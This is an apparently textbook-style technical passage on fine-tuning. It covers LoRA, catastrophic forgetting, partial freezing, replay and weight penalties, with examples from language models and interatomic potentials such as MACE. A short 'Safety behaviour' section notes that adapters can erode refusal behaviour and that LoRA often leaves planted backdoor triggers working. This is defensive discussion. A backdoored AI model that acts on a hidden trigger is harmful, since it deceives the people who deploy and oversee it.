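### Rejecting flagged inputs changes the system

Suppose a screen contains 900 familiar molecules, of which the predictor gets 90% right, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it gets 60% right. The predictor's overall accuracy is 87%. A side head flags 80 of the unfamiliar molecules and 50 of the familiar ones, and staff discard all 130. If the flagged molecules are typical of their groups, the predictor is right about 777 of the remaining 870, or 89.3%.

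Discarding 13% of the molecules raised the accuracy without changing any individual prediction, but 93 of the 130 discarded predictions were correct. The team therefore has to validate the predictor, threshold and rejection rule together.

The effect can build up if the laboratory later retrains on its own results. Nobody tests the discarded molecules, so the next training set lacks them and the next model learns nothing new about that kind of chemistry. Testing a small random sample of flagged molecules would prevent this and show how often the discarded predictions were right.

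### LoRA changes the output without touching the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a widely used in-line adapter. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns as it is, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h_{out} = (W + BA)\,h_{in}, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n}.$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $m$ and $n$, which keeps the adapter small. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted network initially gives the same outputs as the original. Most versions multiply $BA$ by a constant, $\alpha/r$, to control the adapter's strength.

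A 2-by-2 example shows how the output changes:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad W+BA=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(2, 4)$, the original layer outputs $(2, 4)$ and the adapted one outputs $(4, 4)$. If the rest of the model predicts "toxic" whenever the second number is larger than the first, the prediction changes from "toxic" to "non-toxic" even though $W$ is unchanged.

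The input $(2, 0)$ gives $(2, 0)$ with or without the adapter, because $A$ maps it to zero. A LoRA adapter leaves a layer's output unchanged for any input with $BA\,h_{in} = 0$. In a real network, with hundreds of features and adapters in many layers, hardly any input will meet that condition exactly.

An adapter changes the embeddings for every head that reads the adapted encoder. If a team adds LoRA to improve its solubility predictions, it also alters the inputs to the toxicity and warning heads. The warning head might then flag familiar molecules only because their embeddings have moved. The team can avoid this by running the encoder with the adapter for solubility and again without it for the other heads, which takes about twice the computation.

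### Learning and forgetting in language models

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when further training damages a model's existing abilities. LoRA's reputation for causing less of it than full fine-tuning comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained the 2023 language model Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, and measured forgetting by averaging its scores on three tests of common sense and school science.

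| Training data | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full fine-tuning | Old skills, LoRA | Old skills, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Maths questions and answers | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

These results are for LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank in the main comparison. In the two maths rows, the new-skill and old-skill scores come from different points in training.

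Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on code, but also forgot less. On mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off because it learned much more and forgot hardly any more. Raising LoRA's rank generally increased both learning and forgetting, so rank can be used to balance them.

The result on code might only reflect how much each model learned, since a model forgets little if it changes little. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested this by comparing RoBERTa models that had reached equal accuracy on the new task. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in the main comparison, but it forgot more at high learning rates.

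Shuttleworth and colleagues trace the forgetting to a change in the weight matrices. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along them. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions closely resembled pretrained ones. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions, which the team calls "intruder dimensions", resembled no pretrained direction. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting was 0.97.

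They also tested whether the intruders cause the forgetting. In one Llama-2 model trained on maths, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Doing the same to pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the intruders themselves cause the forgetting.

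Results conflict on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when a model is trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, and LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) used BERT, a similar model, and reported average forgetting of 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, so a low forgetting score alone does not show that a model does well on all its tasks.

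Two other studies found no advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on four sets of questions. Across the four sets, full fine-tuning learned 549 questions and forgot 703, while LoRA learned 551 and forgot 705. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found comparable forgetting. It suggests that LoRA helps mainly when the new task is far from what the model already does, as with code, and that translation was too close. The maths results in Biderman and colleagues fit this explanation, because the two methods forgot about equally after training on mathematical web pages, which contain a lot of ordinary English.

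Training settings may explain some of the disagreement too. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is. Researchers are also trying to reduce forgetting in LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates which weights matter most for the old abilities and penalises the adapter for changing them. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) lists several earlier attempts.

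Old abilities still need to be tested when $W$ is frozen, and methods can be compared fairly only when they have learned the same amount.

### Safety behaviour

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests during training, and these refusals depend on the same computation as its other abilities. An adapter that changes this computation could weaken them, even if nobody intended it to. Safety tests of the original model therefore don't show that the adapted one is safe.

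Keeping old behaviour is a problem when that behaviour is a backdoor, which someone has planted in the model and which appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on a clean task can overwrite the link between the trigger and the behaviour, whereas LoRA often leaves it working. The paper argues that low rank alone doesn't explain this well, and it explores ways to make the clean task dominate without first finding the trigger.

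A team that downloads a model from an untrusted source therefore can't rely on a LoRA adapter to remove a backdoor. A side head would not remove one either, because it leaves the model's original behaviour unchanged.

### Forgetting chemistry

Experiments with atomistic models show how much chemistry a model can lose during fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Bulk-oriented Universal Interatomic Potentials for Surfaces*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a MACE model pretrained on bulk crystals, using 2,000 structures of gold surfaces. They also tried replay, which mixes old training data with the new. MACE's version of replay is called multi-head fine-tuning because the old and new data have separate output heads. Unlike a multi-head committee, it updates the encoder.

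| Model | Bulk energy error (meV/atom) | Bulk force error (meV/Å) | Gold energy error (meV/atom) | Gold force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 73 | 12 | 55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 302 | 216 | 1 | 21 |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | 27 | 111 | 2.8 | 28 |

Full fine-tuning cut the energy error on gold by a factor of 12 but raised the error on bulk crystals by a factor of 27. It also raised the error in surface energy for silver, copper, platinum and iridium, which are chemically similar to gold, from 27 to 88 meV/Å². With replay of 200,000 old structures, that error instead fell from 27 to 16 meV/Å², so the model had learned something about metal surfaces in general. Replaying that many structures made training take about 100 times as long.

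Part of the rise in bulk energy error may come from a shift in the zero point of the energy scale. Adding a constant to the energy of every atom of an element changes the total energy but not the forces, and the force error rose only threefold. That is still a serious loss for someone running simulations.

### Freezing some of the layers

Partial freezing leaves whole layers untouched and trains the rest, as surgical fine-tuning does with molecular encoders. LoRA can adjust every layer, but it restricts the weight updates to low rank. It can also train far fewer weights. In *Fine-Tuning a Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential for Oxygen Plasma Interactions with WS2* (2026), partial freezing left 73.4 million of 146.6 million weights trainable, while the two LoRA versions trained 6.8 million and 2.5 million.

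Freezing the early layers seems to reduce accuracy on the new task only slightly. In *Fine-tuning foundation models of materials interatomic potentials with frozen transfer learning*, Radova, Stark and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MACE on hydrogen reacting with copper surfaces. Freezing four groups of layers worked about as well as freezing none. The model with four frozen groups, fine-tuned on 664 structures, was about as accurate as a model trained from scratch on 3,376. Training only the readouts, the last layers that turn atom embeddings into energies, gave the worst results of the frozen versions.

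Training only the output layers does not protect the abilities a model gained in pretraining. *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on SevenNet-0, using simulations of a single battery material. The weights changed little on average because most were frozen, yet errors stayed relatively high on the new material and rose substantially on the pretraining data.

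Like the side heads, Kim and colleagues' method trains only a small part on top of a frozen encoder, but it changes the original output layers instead of adding a second set. Every prediction passes through those layers, so every prediction can change. Had they kept the original layers and trained a copy, the old predictions would have remained available.

### Seven methods on the same model

Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, made the broadest of these comparisons, with seven ways of fine-tuning MACE. On salt water, with a tenth of the available training data, the methods had similar errors on the new task:

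| Method | Energy error (meV/atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.47 | 42.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.45 | 43.8 |
| LoRA | 0.30 | 41.5 |
| Replay | 0.43 | 42.0 |
| Partial freezing, two versions | 0.46 and 0.74 | 44.2 and 52.6 |

Most of the force errors differ by less than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 5 meV/Å. Models with similar average errors can also behave very differently in simulations. The model trained from scratch looks as good as the others by force error, but it failed to reproduce how water molecules arrange themselves around chloride ions, which all the fine-tuned models got nearly right.

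The methods differed much more in how well they preserved accuracy on the original inorganic data. Full fine-tuning on small organic and biological molecules raised the force error on that data by orders of magnitude. LoRA raised it less, and replay kept it close to the original model's. Full fine-tuning was the most accurate on the new molecules.

Tompa and colleagues also looked for "holes", arrangements in which atoms that are too close together attract each other instead of repelling. For each salt-water model, they generated 500 random crystals and repeatedly relaxed and shook them to see whether any collapsed. Replay and training only the readouts each produced few or no collapses, while full fine-tuning and LoRA produced a significant number. Partial freezing that left interaction layers trainable was among the worst methods. Without replay, more training data led to more holes, even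 as accuracy on salt water improved.

The holes did not disrupt ordinary simulations at moderate temperatures, so a team that studies only salt water may never notice them. They matter more in searches for new crystal structures, which deliberately include unusual arrangements. Replay needed about 3 to 15 times as much computation as full fine-tuning.

The readout result and the forgetting in SevenNet-0 come from tests that measure different things, so they need not conflict. New readouts can raise the error on ordinary crystals by shifting their energies, without making atoms attract each other at short range. A team therefore needs more than one test of what its model has kept.

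Errors from poor set-up can also look like forgetting. MACE predicts energies relative to those of isolated atoms, and Tompa and colleagues found that bad estimates of these reference values made force errors two to three times larger on battery materials. In simulations of ice, every fine-tuned model became unstable with the bad values but was stable with better ones. This problem may partly explain some earlier reports of forgetting, but it can't explain all forgetting, because the large losses on inorganic data occurred with good reference values.

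*A Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Free-Energy Surface for the First Step of MIL-101(Cr)* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and replay, but uses lower loss weights for full fine-tuning, so any difference in results could come from the loss weights as well as the method.

### Staying close to the original weights

An adapter can be large. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties*, Grandel, Benner and George (2026) used a full-rank version of LoRA, which can represent any change to $W$, and penalised the size of the added part. They fine-tuned a separate MACE model for each of 53 materials, using ten structures per material, and predicted the materials' vibrations. They also tested whether the models could find new crystal phases for the nine unstable materials, and scored this by F1 (higher is better).

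| Method | Vibration error (THz) | F1 for new phases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Replay | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Penalised added weights | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Every method greatly improved the predicted vibrations, but only the penalised version got no worse at finding new phases. Its lead over the original model, 0.66 against 0.63, is too small to mean much with nine materials. Replay did worst, possibly because the team replayed only 100 old structures.

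Adding full-rank weights to a frozen matrix doesn't restrict the model, so the penalty probably accounts for much of the benefit. The natural comparison would be full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, but this study's full fine-tuning used ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

How far the weights move is still only a rough guide to forgetting. Kim and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times lower, which kept the weights close to their original values, but the model still forgot a lot. A method called elastic weight consolidation moved the weights by a similar amount and forgot much less. It adds a penalty that depends on each weight's importance:

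$$L = L_{new} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

$F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the loss on pretraining data with respect to weight $i$. If $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight with $F_i = 100$ by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5, while moving a weight with $F_i = 0.01$ by the same amount adds only 0.00005. The model can therefore learn the new task mostly through weights that matter little to the old one.

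To check this measure of importance, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the pretrained weights. Accuracy on the old data fell rapidly once the noise reached 0.01. When they put most of the same total noise on unimportant weights, accuracy held until the noise reached about 0.1.

Combining this penalty with replay worked best, keeping the loss on old data close to that of the original model. Replay alone also kept errors low, but in simulations of lithium nitride it produced unphysically short bonds between lithium atoms, which the combined method avoided.

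### Guarantees, tests and ways back

| Change | Guaranteed without testing | Needs measuring | Can removing the added part undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side head | The original prediction is identical for every input, if preprocessing, stored averages and precision stay the same | Quality of the warnings, and results after rejection | Yes, by deleting the head and its rejection rule |
| In-line adapter | The pretrained weights are intact, but their outputs are not | New task, old tasks, other heads on the encoder, and safety behaviour | Yes, if the team has kept the adapter separate |
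| Partial freezing | Only the outputs of layers before the first trainable one | New task, old tasks and behaviour on unusual inputs | No, the team needs a saved copy of the changed layers |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing | The same as for partial freezing, plus every other head on the encoder | No, the team needs a saved copy of the whole model |

With partial freezing, the position of the frozen layers matters. If the first three layers are frozen, their outputs stay the same, and a side head that reads the third layer keeps working. If the first layer is trainable and the rest are frozen, every later layer receives different inputs, so the side head may stop working.

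Developers often merge a LoRA adapter into the weights, storing $W + BA$ as a single matrix so that predictions take no extra computation. Subtracting $BA$ later may not recover $W$ exactly. In 16-bit precision, a weight of 1 plus a change of 0.0003 rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.0003 then gives 0.9997, which rounds to about 0.9995.

Mixing a fine-tuned encoder's weights with its original ones, as WiSE-FT does, only partly restores the original model. Restoring it exactly requires a saved copy of the original encoder weights, output head and stored normalisation averages.
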